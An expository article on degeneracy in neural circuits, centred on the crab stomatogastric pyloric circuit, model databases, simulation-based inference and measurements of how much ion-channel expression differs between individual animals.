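# Degenerate neural circuits and the search for a unique mechanism

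## What it means for neural circuits to be degenerate

Degeneracy is a property of systems in which different structures produce the same function. In neuroscience, the most thoroughly studied case is a circuit of about a dozen neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. In recordings from two healthy crabs of the same species, three groups of neurons fire one after another, in the same order and at similar points in the cycle. Yet a given ionic current, or a given connection between two neurons, may be several times stronger in one crab than in the other. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, puts the variation at two- to sixfold for many of the parameters that matter to the circuit's dynamics, and describes each animal as having its own "good enough" solution.

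A recording of the rhythm, however long and clean, is not enough to identify the currents and connections that produced it, because many other combinations would have produced the same recording. The same problem arises when neuroscientists explain a choice made by an animal with millions of neurons, and when researchers explain what a trained artificial neural network does. It is easiest to see in a circuit like the crab's, which is small enough to describe neuron by neuron.

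### The pyloric circuit

A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that let particular charged atoms (sodium, potassium, calcium) cross it. The flow through all the channels of one type is a membrane current, and its size at any moment is

I = g × p × (V − E)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which the flow through that channel type stops, and p is the fraction of the channels open at that moment. The remaining term, g, is the maximal conductance: how readily the current would flow with every channel open. More channels of a type mean a larger g. The fraction p changes from one millisecond to the next, while g stays roughly fixed over the time of a recording, so modellers treat the maximal conductances as the main parameters of a neuron.

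Most real neurons have more than a dozen types of ion channel, according to *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space*, a modelling study of granule cells. Even the model neurons in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a study of the pyloric circuit, have nine currents each, including one sodium current, two calcium currents and three potassium currents.

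Together these currents produce spikes and, in some neurons, bursts, which are rapid runs of spikes separated by silence. Neurons affect one another through synapses. At an inhibitory synapse, spikes in one neuron open channels in the next that hold its voltage down and keep it from spiking. At an electrical synapse, current passes directly between two cells, so their voltages rise and fall together. A model represents the strength of each synapse as another maximal conductance.

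Inhibition can also cause a neuron to fire. While an inhibitory synapse holds the neuron's voltage down, an inward current called I_H slowly switches on and pushes the voltage back up. I_H is still on when the inhibition stops, so the neuron overshoots into a burst, which is called rebound. A potassium current called I_A also recovers during the inhibition, and it delays the burst by resisting the rise in voltage. A neuron with a lot of both currents can therefore begin its burst at about the same moment as a neuron with little of both. Even at the level of single cells, different sets of conductances can give the same result.

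The pyloric circuit sits in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 neurons. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* counts about a third of them as the circuit's core. One is the anterior burster (AB), which bursts without any rhythmic input. Electrical synapses join it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, and these three cells, the pacemaker kernel, always fire together. The other core neurons, one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and five pyloric (PY) neurons, are followers. All the chemical synapses among these cells are inhibitory.

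In each cycle, the kernel bursts and silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, both begin to recover, and LP rebounds first. LP's burst holds back the PY neurons and also inhibits the kernel. The PY neurons then fire and inhibit LP until the next kernel burst silences both again. How long LP and PY each take to rebound depends on the strength of the inhibition they receive and on their own membrane currents. The result is the pyloric rhythm, in which PD fires first, then LP, then PY. In the spiny lobster, this rhythm produces an ordered series of muscle contractions that constantly filters the contents of the foregut, as *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes. A circuit that produces a rhythmic motor pattern without rhythmic input is a central pattern generator. This one keeps working after an experimenter removes the ganglion from the animal,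 which is a large part of its appeal.

A well-known pair of computer models shows how much two such circuits can differ. The pair comes from *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), which simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) reprints the two models, whose voltage traces are nearly identical even though their membrane and synaptic conductances are very different. The LP neuron in one model has a calcium-dependent potassium current, and the other model works without it.

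### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists generally use the definition of degeneracy from Edelman and Gally's *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), "the ability of elements that are structurally different to perform the same function". Their standard example is the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, and the 64 codons specify only 20 amino acids. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* points out that UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them leaves the protein unchanged.

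Redundancy differs from degeneracy in that identical elements perform the same function. Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016) make this distinction in *Variability of Neuronal Responses*. The five PY neurons of one crab are close to redundant because they fire at nearly the same time and do nearly the same job, whereas the pyloric circuits of two different crabs are degenerate.

The difference matters because identical copies behave alike in every condition, whereas different structures may behave alike in one condition and differently in another. The serine codons show this too. If the middle letter changes to A, UCU becomes a codon for tyrosine, while UCA becomes a signal to stop building the protein. Bernard gives an example from physics, where the word was in use earlier. The 2s and 2p electron orbitals of the hydrogen atom have different shapes but the same energy, until a magnetic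 or electric field separates their energies. Similarly, *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) reports that, in a large family of model circuits, those with similar behaviour sometimes respond very differently when an experimenter alters their conductances.

Whether a circuit is degenerate depends on what counts as "the same function", which the researcher chooses. In adult lobsters, Bucher and colleagues (2005), in *Animal-to-animal variability in motor pattern production in adults and during growth*, found that cycle length and the number of spikes per burst were not tightly maintained from animal to animal. Phase was maintained, meaning that each neuron began and ended its burst at about the same fraction of the cycle regardless of cycle length. A fast lobster and a slow one therefore perform the same function if the criterion is firing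 order and phase, but not if it also includes cycle length. A parameter set is one complete assignment of values to a circuit's conductances and synaptic strengths. The solution set is all the parameter sets that meet the stated criterion, so a stricter criterion shrinks it. A circuit is degenerate if its solution set contains parameter sets that really differ.

More recent definitions have moved in this direction. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, define degeneracy as "multiple sets of solutions that can produce very similar system performance". This definition no longer refers to elements, and it requires only an approximate match, which suits circuits better than the exact equivalence of two codons.

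The circuits discussed so far differ in their parameters but share a wiring diagram. Circuits can also differ in wiring, when different groups of neurons or different connections among them carry out the same function. And they can differ in dynamics, when different patterns of neural activity lead to the same behaviour. Chervyakov and colleagues use birdsong as an example of differing dynamics. A song can contain similar sounds at several points, but the sequence of activity states in the brain area that drives the vocal muscles doesn't repeat within the song. Different spike patterns must therefore be able to produce similar muscle contractions within a single bird, from one moment to the next.

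Bernard complained in 2023 that neuroscience was stuck at the second of J. B. S. Haldane's four stages in accepting an idea, and that it found degeneracy interesting but perverse. A 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues, whose five authors include both Bernard and Marder, takes examples from single cells, small and large circuits and cognition, and from organisms as different as bacteria and humans. The existence of degeneracy in small circuits no longer seems to be in serious dispute, but its benefits are less certain. Albantakis and colleagues write that it permits the variation between individuals that creates potential for evolution. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, had argued at greater length that it makes organisms both robust and able to evolve, but was only cautiously optimistic about the link. The problem of finding a mechanism does not depend on whether degeneracy has these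 benefits.

### Why many solutions are to be expected

It would be surprising if circuits like these had only one solution, and a very small model shows why. Suppose a neuron has just two currents, potassium and sodium, with channels that are always open. Its resting voltage is the point where the two currents cancel:

V = (g_K × E_K + g_Na × E_Na) / (g_K + g_Na)

If E_K is −80 millivolts and E_Na is +50, the neuron rests at −67 millivolts whenever g_K is nine times g_Na. Conductances of 9 and 1 give this resting potential, and so do 18 and 2. On a graph with one conductance on each axis, the solutions form a line, because one requirement on two parameters leaves one dimension of freedom.

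With N adjustable parameters and M independent properties to hold at given values, the solution set ordinarily has N − M dimensions. This is because, for small changes, the change in the properties is a matrix times the change in the parameters, and a matrix with N columns and M rows sends at least N − M independent directions to zero. Moving the parameters along one of those directions therefore leaves the properties unchanged, to a first approximation.

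By this count, the pyloric circuit has many free dimensions. The model in Alonso and Marder (2020), *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, has 31 maximal conductances. The targets for its normal rhythm were a frequency of one cycle per second and a duty cycle (the fraction of the cycle a neuron spends bursting) of about 20 per cent for each of PD, LP and PY. These four targets leave 27 free dimensions, or 25 if the phases at which LP and PY start to fire are also fixed.

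In *Ion channel correlations emerge from the simultaneous regulation of multiple neuronal properties*, Yang and Prescott (2019) warn against inferring degeneracy from the number of channels, N, alone. A neuron must also regulate several properties, such as aspects of its excitability and its energy use, and each one raises M, the number of regulated properties. In *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties*, Yang and colleagues (2022) show that each property has its own set of solutions, and the neuron's channel combination must belong to all of them. Of the many combinations that get one property right, few also get the others right. Regulating n properties takes at least n adjustable channels for a unique solution and at least n + 1 for a degenerate one.

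A researcher might score a circuit on four measures, but the animal may have to meet ten requirements. If so, the set of solutions found in the laboratory is larger than the set available to the animal, and some of the apparent degeneracy comes from the researcher's criterion.

The count also doesn't measure how common solutions are. A sheet of paper in a room has two dimensions but takes up almost none of the space, so a random search would seldom hit it. Alonso and Marder had to use an optimisation method for this reason when they looked for models that keep their rhythm as the temperature changes. A count of zero doesn't guarantee a single solution either. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown and one requirement, but two solutions. Real criteria also allow a range of values. If any resting voltage from −68 to −66 millivolts will do, the line in the example above widens into a wedge, with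 g_K anywhere from about 8.3 to 9.8 times g_Na.

### Identifiability, and the level of a mechanism

The neuron described earlier would rest at −67 millivolts whether its conductances were 9 and 1 nanosiemens or 18 and 2. Injecting 10 picoamperes of current distinguishes the two cases, because the voltage shifts by 1 millivolt if the conductances add up to 10 nanosiemens but by only half a millivolt if they add up to 20. The parameters are now identifiable, which means that the available evidence, under stated assumptions, fits only one parameter set. If we instead assume that the neuron might have a third current of unknown size, the same two measurements again fit a whole line of parameter sets.

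Degeneracy, which concerns a system and a function, is easy to confuse with identifiability, which concerns what a particular body of evidence can establish. *Virtual brain twins*, a review of computer models fitted to individual patients' brains, distinguishes failures of identification caused by degeneracy from those caused by poor data or an oversimplified model. The review treats the second kind as a technical problem that better measurements and models can address.

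The distinction is useful but less clean than it looks, because in the example a further measurement also resolved an ambiguity caused by degeneracy. Enough measurements of one crab might determine its conductances, but no amount of data will yield a single set of conductances that underlies the pyloric rhythm in all crabs, because crabs do not share one.

Whether the second question has a good answer of some other kind depends on the level at which one asks it. A mechanism consists of the parts of a system, with their properties and interactions, that produce a behaviour, and the same mechanism can be described at several levels. At the level of parameters, the description is a list of conductances and synaptic strengths. At the level of dynamics, it is an account of how activity evolves; for example, a kernel bursts by itself, and its followers fire in turn as they recover from inhibition.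 At the level of the algorithm, it is the procedure that leads from inputs to outputs. The algorithm matters little for a circuit that repeats one cycle, but it matters a good deal for one that makes a choice. An animal that hears clicks on both sides and must turn towards the side with more could keep a running difference between left and right, or it could keep two separate counts and compare them at the end. If neither procedure makes errors, both will lead to the same choice on every trial.

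A system can be degenerate at one of these levels and not at another. The crabs differ widely in their parameters, yet a single account of the dynamics covers them. Other rhythms are degenerate in their dynamics. Marder and colleagues (2005) note that a circuit's rhythm can arise either from neurons that burst in isolation or from interactions within the circuit, as when two neurons inhibit each other and so alternate. A recording of two alternating bursts isn't enough to distinguish these mechanisms. In *Degenerate neuronal and circuit mechanisms important for generating rhythmic motor patterns* (2024), Calabrese and Marder review work on such circuits since their 1996 survey. They point to evidence that several mechanisms, each tied to a different state of the circuit, may support rhythms within the same animal. They think the newer studies, despite enormous technical advances, reveal ambiguities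 that complicate our understanding of circuit dynamics.

A claim to have found "the mechanism" of a behaviour is therefore incomplete until its level is clear. In both of the models that Bernard reprints, LP fires after the kernel's inhibition ends, but LP may need its calcium-dependent potassium current to fire normally in only one of them.

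## Mapping the parameter sets that produce the same rhythm

The two near-identical rhythms that Bernard reprints come from very different circuits, but circuits that produce this rhythm could still be rare. To find out, a researcher needs to map the full set of such circuits, including how far it extends and which parameters hardly vary within it. Prinz, Bucher and Marder did this for the pyloric circuit by listing a few values for each part of a model circuit, simulating every combination, and keeping the circuits whose output matched recordings from lobsters.

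Neuroscientists often average their measurements over animals, or compare each preparation only with itself before and after a treatment. Both methods treat the differences between animals as noise. If many parameter sets can produce the same rhythm, part of that noise may be real differences between healthy circuits.

### Building 20 million circuits

The model has one cell for the pacemaker kernel (the AB neuron and the two PD neurons), one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons together. Each cell has eight membrane currents, and seven inhibitory synapses join the three cells. The kernel inhibits LP and PY through two synapses each, because AB and PD release different transmitters. AB's glutamate acts and fades quickly, while PD's acetylcholine acts more slowly. The other three synapses run from LP to the kernel, from LP to PY, and from PY to LP.

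Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and also allowed 1 nanosiemens for the three synapses onto PY. A strength of 0 removes the synapse, while 100 nanosiemens is enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage near the level at which the synaptic current stops, for as long as the input lasts.

The modellers took the neurons from an existing database of almost 1.7 million model neurons that differ only in their maximal conductances. A candidate for the kernel had to burst by itself about every one to two seconds and resemble the living kernel in several other ways. Nine models passed, and the modellers kept five. A candidate for a follower had to be silent or fire slowly when alone, and it had to rebound with a burst after both weak and strong inhibition. LP candidates had to start that burst within 250 milliseconds of the end of the weak inhibition,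 and PY candidates after 300 to 500 milliseconds. From the 31 LP models and 57 PY models that passed, the modellers kept five LP models and six PY models, chosen to differ as much as possible.

The database covers 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons. Four synapses with five possible strengths and three with six give 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths. Together these make 20,250,000 circuits, which took a cluster of computers several months to simulate and classify.

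Most of these circuits failed to produce the pyloric rhythm. In some, one cell stayed silent or never stopped spiking. In others, PY burst only on every second cycle, or all three cells burst in turn but PY came before LP. The synaptic strengths sometimes explained the failure. In two circuits with the reversed order, the slow synapse onto LP and the fast synapse onto PY were both strong, so PY escaped from inhibition first. More often there was no obvious explanation. Five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced five quite different patterns.

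### How the criterion sets the count

Prinz and colleagues began with a loose criterion based only on the order of firing. In every cycle, the kernel had to stop firing before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. They then applied a much stricter criterion based on recordings of 99 lobsters, from which they measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period, the length of each burst and the phase at which each follower starts. A model circuit passed only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean. Finally, they picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from those that passed, and for each looked for others that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every feature.

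| Criterion | Circuits that meet it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Correct order of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Within 10% of the fast circuit on all 15 | 534 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the medium circuit on all 15 | 633 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the slow circuit on all 15 | 207 | 0.001% |

The choice of criterion affects the number of accepted circuits much more than their variety. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a rhythm that passed on all 15 features. Among the 452,516 circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, and most of them still did so within the three small groups. In one pair of circuits that the modellers display side by side, every conductance shown differs by at least a factor of three.

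The 15 features also constrain a circuit less than 15 independent features would, because six of them determine the rest: the period, the three burst lengths, the gap between the kernel's burst and LP's, and the gap between LP's burst and PY's. Adding burst lengths and gaps gives the delays, and dividing by the period gives the duty cycles and phases. By the earlier count, a model with 31 maximal conductances would have 25 free dimensions even if all 15 features had to take exact values.

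The lobsters' range is also wide. It allows any period from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, and LP may start between 43 and 64 per cent of the way through the cycle. That range is suitable for deciding what counts as a lobster's rhythm, but the groups of 534, 633 and 207 are more useful for finding what else could have produced a recording from one particular lobster.

The percentages are shares of the circuits the modellers chose, not the probability that a circuit assembled at random would work. A different choice of synaptic strengths or neurons would have given different percentages. This objection does not undermine the finding that circuits with closely matching output can have strengths at opposite ends of the range for a given synapse.

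### What the working circuits had in common

The synapse from LP to PY was an exception. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the 452,516 circuits, and it never exceeded 30. Experimenters had already found it to be weak in living lobsters. Prinz and colleagues don't spell out a reason, but the timing of the rhythm suggests one. In the average lobster, the PY neurons begin to fire about 60 milliseconds before LP stops, and strong inhibition from LP would tend to prevent that.

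The period of the rhythm depended mostly on the kernel. When isolated, the five model kernels burst every 1.46 to 1.64 seconds, and the periods of the working circuits were either close to one of these five values or longer. The fast, medium and slow groups each contained every version of LP and PY, but they contained different kernels.

Some synapse strengths were common in working circuits but not required. The kernel's fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and its slow synapse onto LP weak. Its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong, while the fast one could have any strength. This arrangement releases LP from inhibition before PY and so favours the correct order. The synapse from PY back to LP also tended to be strong. Experiments on the animal had found the same pattern. Since the modellers had not selected for it, the agreement is some evidence that the simplified circuit captures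 how the real one works.

These regularities in the circuits' dynamics are more useful to someone looking for a mechanism than any single parameter set would be. The kernel sets the period across nearly half a million circuits that share few of their parameter values, and in these circuits LP strongly tends to recover first because its inhibition fades sooner.

### Where a grid runs out

The grid varied each neuron's eight membrane conductances only as a set, so the 24 membrane conductances across the three cells never varied independently. Varying all 31 conductances over five values each would take 5³¹ simulations, more than 4 × 10²¹, which is too many to run. Neighbouring synaptic strengths in the grid also differ by about a factor of three, which is too coarse to show how finely a synapse needs tuning, or whether two distant solutions belong to one continuous region.

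The grid also offered the most options for the synapses, which may be the parameters that need the least precision. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* starts from 100 pyloric models and randomly changes their conductances in increasing steps of up to 100 per cent. In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes of the same relative size to the membrane conductances. Some of that difference may arise because these models have 27 membrane conductances and only seven synapses. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every parameter can vary as freely as the synapses do in the 2004 database.

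Those 100 models came from optimisation, which does not need a grid. The modellers wrote a cost function that measures how far a simulated rhythm is from the target, and used a genetic algorithm to evolve parameter sets with lower and lower scores. The resulting conductances again varied many-fold. Optimisation finds solutions efficiently, but it does not show how much of the solution set it has missed.

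### Learning the solution set from simulations

Simulation-based inference goes after the whole set. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, applied one form of it to the pyloric circuit. The method rests on Bayes' rule,

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

where θ is a parameter set and x is the recorded activity, or a list of its features. The prior, p(θ), describes which parameter sets are plausible before anyone looks at the recording. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that a circuit with parameters θ would produce x. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of each parameter set given the recording, and so it amounts to a graded version of the solution set: high where the parameters fit the data, near zero where they do not.

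For a detailed circuit model, nobody can calculate the likelihood. A simulator with random noise in it produces examples of x, but the probability of one particular x would require a sum over every way the noise could have unfolded. Gonçalves and colleagues get round this in four steps:

1. Draw many parameter sets at random from the prior.
2. Simulate the circuit for each one and record the features of its activity.
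3. Train an artificial neural network on these pairs. Its input is the features, x, and its output is a whole probability distribution over parameter sets, q(θ | x). Training adjusts the network to make the sum of −log q(θ | x) over all the simulated pairs as small as possible.
4. Give the trained network the features of a real recording, and read off the distribution.

The quantity in step 3 is large whenever the network assigns a low probability to the parameters that produced x. On average it is smallest when q equals the true posterior, so with enough simulations and a flexible enough network, training brings q to the posterior. For the neuron with two currents from the previous section, the training data would pair a resting voltage of −67 millivolts with potassium and sodium conductances of 9 and 1, 18 and 2, and 4.5 and 0.5. The network would do best by spreading its probability for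 that voltage along the line on which the potassium conductance is nine times the sodium conductance. A network trained to give a single best guess would not reveal that line.

Gonçalves and colleagues first checked the method on a model of a visual neuron for which a standard technique can compute the posterior, and the two answers agreed. They then used a single-neuron model with eight parameters to test how the result depends on which features the model must match. Given only the number of spikes, the method returned a broad distribution, and the most probable parameters gave the right number of spikes at the wrong times. The distribution narrowed with four features and again with seven. Seven features constrained the potassium conductance tightly, but not the time constant of the neuron's adaptation to a lasting stimulus. A genetic algorithm on the same task found parameter sets that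 fitted equally well, but they were concentrated in small parts of the posterior.

For the pyloric circuit, the researchers used the 2004 model with a little random noise added to each cell, and let all 31 conductances vary at once. They summarised a recording from the motor nerves of one crab by the 15 earlier features and three more, which excluded models whose voltage stuck at a high plateau during bursts. All three cells burst in only 174,000 of the 18.5 million simulations, less than 1 per cent, and the researchers trained the network on those alone. In the 2004 database, a fifth of the circuits had passed the test for burst order. The two studies used different ranges for the synapses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the earlier success came from choosing well-behaved neurons in advance.

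### Whether the working sets join up, and what compensates for what

The posterior was wide, as expected from the grid. Gonçalves and colleagues picked two parameter sets from it that lay far apart but gave almost the same output, and found a route between them that stayed in regions of high probability. Many parameters changed substantially along the route, while the simulated rhythm stayed nearly constant. But when they left the route in the direction that lowered the probability fastest, the rhythm broke down within about one twenty-seventh of the route's length.

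A circuit can move gradually between solutions in a connected region without losing its rhythm, which it could not do if the solutions formed separate islands. But a route between one pair of solutions does not show that all solutions are connected, and Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to rule out an isolated island that the method never found. They recommend running the method from several starting points, or with many simulations in the first round. They also describe going much beyond 30 parameters as a challenge, because the difficulty of estimating a full posterior grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

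Across all the solutions in the same posterior, most parameters ranged widely and most pairs showed little correlation. To test whether the parameters still had to compensate for one another, the researchers drew each of the 31 separately from its own range of working values. The assembled circuits rarely produced a pyloric rhythm, even though each value worked in some other combination.

To find out which parameters depend on each other, they took one working circuit, held 29 of its parameters fixed, and asked which values of the remaining two would keep the rhythm. Those values now formed a narrow band, often slanted, so that changing one parameter required a particular change in the other. They repeated this for every pair in 500 working circuits and averaged the results. The dependence was much stronger than it had appeared in the overall correlations, where the other 29 parameters differ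 from circuit to circuit and blur the relation between any two. The dependence was strongest between conductances of the same neuron and mostly weak between different neurons.

One of these pairs is easy to interpret. In all three model cells, the conductances for I_A and I_H rose together, so their opposite effects on the timing of the rebound burst can cancel. In experiments, living PD and LP neurons also increased their I_H when given extra I_A channels. The strength of the inhibition a model cell receives could also trade off against its own I_H. That fits experiments with the dynamic clamp, in which a computer injects into a living neuron the current that an artificial conductance or synapse would produce. Gonçalves and colleagues call the agreement qualitative, but here too the method made its predictions without using data from these experiments.

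### Do animals use this freedom?

None of these results shows that lobsters or crabs differ in this way. A model can have a large solution set even if every living animal falls within a small part of it. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues raised this objection to the 2004 study. They questioned whether databases of models are adequate for deciding how nervous systems are built, compared the study's conclusion with their own experiments and models, and argued that the question was still open. They were blunter in their summary of the article's significance, where they wrote of "a dangerous misunderstanding in the field".

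Szűcs and Selverston, two of the critics, also argued from experiments that the parameters are tightly regulated. In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*, they reasoned that if each lobster balanced its conductances in its own way, blocking one type of channel should upset each balance differently. They blocked I_A with a drug in the pyloric circuits of 12 lobsters. The rhythm sped up consistently, by 52.6 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10.8, and the shape of the PD burst changed in the same direction across animals. When they blocked either of the two kinds of inhibitory synapse, the changes were again consistent, and the variation between animals did not increase significantly.

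This is a good test, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the lack of a significant increase in a dozen animals is weak evidence that nothing varies. The result also bears most directly on the channel that the drug blocks. Four of the five kernels in the 2004 database have nearly the same I_A conductance, so fairly similar responses to the drug might not have been surprising even there. Different parameter sets also need not respond differently to every change. Onasch and Gjorgjieva found that similar circuits sometimes respond differently, which doesn't mean they always do.

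Some of the critics later built their own model, and its results conflict less with the 2004 study than the title of their earlier article suggests. Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008), in *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, recorded from six LP neurons, each isolated from its circuit. When left alone, the neurons differed a good deal, with mean intervals between spikes ranging from about 47 to 204 milliseconds. Their responses to injected current were more alike. As the current became less negative, all six went from short, regular bursts to longer, irregular ones, and then towards continuous spiking.

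They fitted 20 parameters of a detailed model to one of these neurons, then changed its conductances one at a time. How far each could change again depended on the criterion. When the voltage trace had to match closely, one potassium conductance could vary by less than 1 per cent, while a slow calcium conductance could fall to a tenth of its value or rise tenfold with no detectable effect. When the model only had to keep the neuron's general trends in response to current, the tightest limit widened to about 17 per cent either way.

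Changing one parameter at a time also understates that freedom, because the other parameters cannot compensate. In the two-current neuron, g_K can vary only within a narrow range if g_Na is fixed, but the two can increase together without limit. Nowotny and colleagues found something similar in their own model. When they shifted one calcium conductance by 30 per cent and refitted the model with three conductances free to change, the fit was about as good as before, with slightly different parameters. They concluded that a fairly wide region of parameters performs similarly, and thought that real neurons probably lie somewhere between complete genetic determination and almost unlimited variety.

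### What modelling alone can answer

Prinz and colleagues wrote that their results suggested "that there could be considerable animal-to-animal variability", and they listed this among predictions for others to check. Much of the criticism does not apply to a claim this tentative. Their result invalidates the seemingly safe inference that a rhythm so similar across animals must come from equally similar conductances. Szűcs and Selverston accept that the inference is not automatic, so they looked for other evidence.

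The modellers can also point out that a grid, an optimiser and simulation-based inference all find widely different circuits with similar output, so the result doesn't depend on one search method. But all three searches used essentially the same equations, so their agreement cannot reveal an error in the simplifications those equations make. The equations treat each neuron as a single electrical compartment and all the PY neurons as one cell, leave out two types of neuron that interact with the circuit, and use the same rules for how each channel type opens and closes in every neuron. The single-compartment simplification may matter, because coupling between separate compartments is important in Nowotny and colleagues' LP model.

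Modellers can at least add requirements that their models must meet. Prinz and colleagues noted that a real pyloric circuit must keep working when hormones and transmitters alter its neurons and synapses, and that requiring the same of models could shrink the solution set further. Yang and colleagues' argument about neurons that must regulate several properties at once leads to the same expectation. Simulations can show how far the set would shrink, but only for the requirements that modellers think to include.

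In 2012, modellers still disagreed about how to handle the many parameter sets that can produce the same rhythm. According to Lamb and Calabrese (2012), some looked for one ideal set or used averaged values, while others had turned to ensemble modelling, in which a researcher builds and studies many working versions of a circuit. An ensemble is the safer choice for studying what a circuit could be like, but it cannot show which versions exist in real animals. That requires measuring the conductances of individual animals.

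## Measuring how much individual animals differ

To compare a conductance across animals, an experimenter has to find the same neuron in each of them. In most brains this is impossible, because each type of neuron has thousands of members that can't be told apart. But every crab's stomatogastric ganglion has one LP neuron and two PD neurons, which an experimenter can recognise by when they fire and which nerves carry their spikes. So if LP has three times as many channels of some type in one crab as in another, the difference is not due to mixing up cells.

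### Measuring the channels of one cell

The most direct method is the voltage clamp. An amplifier holds the neuron's voltage at a chosen value by injecting just enough current to cancel the flow through the channels, so the injected current reveals the size of the membrane current. Drugs that block the other channels leave one current to measure. Rearranging the earlier equation then gives the maximal conductance:

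g = I / (p × (V − E))

If 40 nanoamperes flow through fully open potassium channels when the membrane potential is 0 and the reversal potential is −80 millivolts, the conductance is 40/80 = 0.5 microsiemens. Measuring each current requires its own drugs and sequence of voltages, so one neuron usually yields only a few conductances.

A cell builds its channels from messenger RNA (mRNA), a working copy of the channel's gene, and counting mRNA gives more measurements per neuron. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, measured mRNA in the cardiac ganglion, the nine-neuron circuit that drives a crab's heart. They chilled the ganglion in antifreeze, pulled out single neurons with fine forceps and dissolved each one. They then converted its RNA to DNA and repeatedly copied a chosen stretch of that DNA. Each cycle roughly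 doubles the amount, so the starting amount can be calculated from the number of cycles needed to reach a detectable level. A neuron with eight times as many copies of a gene's mRNA reaches that level about three cycles sooner. The researchers could measure mRNA from up to six genes in one cell.

An mRNA count is only a proxy for a conductance, since a cell might make more protein from some copies than from others. Tobin and colleagues cite earlier work on stomatogastric neurons in which mRNA counts and voltage-clamp conductances were correlated. For channels that nobody has checked this way, differences in mRNA are weaker evidence of differences in current.

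### Telling real variation from error

An error of one copying cycle changes the count by a factor of two. Several-fold differences between crabs could therefore be mostly measurement error, and the measurement destroys the cell, so it can't be repeated.

The two PD neurons of one crab offer a way round this. They belong to the same animal, electrical synapses join them, and they fire together. If the counts are mostly error, two PD neurons from one crab should differ as much as two from different crabs. Let a be the level typical of one crab, and let e₁ and e₂ be whatever separates each of its two neurons from that level, so that the counts are a + e₁ and a + e₂. If the e terms are independent, the correlation between the two counts across crabs is

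r = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance. A correlation near 1 means that differences between crabs far outweigh everything else. The test is also conservative, because any real difference between the two neurons counts as error.

Schulz and colleagues measured mRNA in both PD neurons of eight crabs. The mRNA counts for the I_H channel varied three- to fourfold across the animals, but the two neurons in each crab matched closely. The same was true of *shal*, the gene for a channel that carries I_A. Otopalik, Lane and colleagues (2017) replot these results in *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, a review of the proteins that form electrical synapses in invertebrates.

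This control could miss an error that affects both of a crab's PD neurons. If an experimenter took longer to freeze one crab's ganglion, for example, the counts in both neurons might fall together and still match. But such an error should lower the counts for every gene. Across the 16 neurons, the I_H and *shal* counts were only weakly correlated, so an error that scaled all the counts in a cell cannot account for most of the variation. The ratio of *shal* to I_H also differed between crabs and matched within each pair.

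The crab heart's five large motor neurons are electrically coupled and burst together, but Tobin and colleagues found that large cells from one crab were no more alike in their mRNA than large cells from different crabs. Either the measurements contain a lot of error, or neurons that do the same job in one animal really differ.

Correlations between genes suggest that the measured differences are real, because errors that affect each gene separately would weaken such correlations. Tobin and colleagues compared every pair of eight channel genes. In 15 of the 28 pairs, cells with more mRNA for one channel tended to have more for the other. Six of these correlations were strong, with an R² (the share of the variance that a straight line accounts for) of at least 0.6. The highest R², 0.83, was for the genes for a calcium channel and a potassium channel.

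Errors that affect a whole cell would create false correlations, so the researchers adjusted each count by the cell's amount of 18S, an RNA that all cells contain. They accepted a pair only if its correlation was significant both with and without the adjustment, which removed one pair. Later work on currents supports their interpretation. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* (Wenning, Norris and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the heart's large cells can synchronize with different levels of the same membrane conductances.

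### How large the differences are

Otopalik and colleagues report two- to sixfold ranges of channel expression and conductance densities for many cell types and genes in the two crab ganglia. Tobin and colleagues report three- to ninefold ranges of mRNA in the heart cells.

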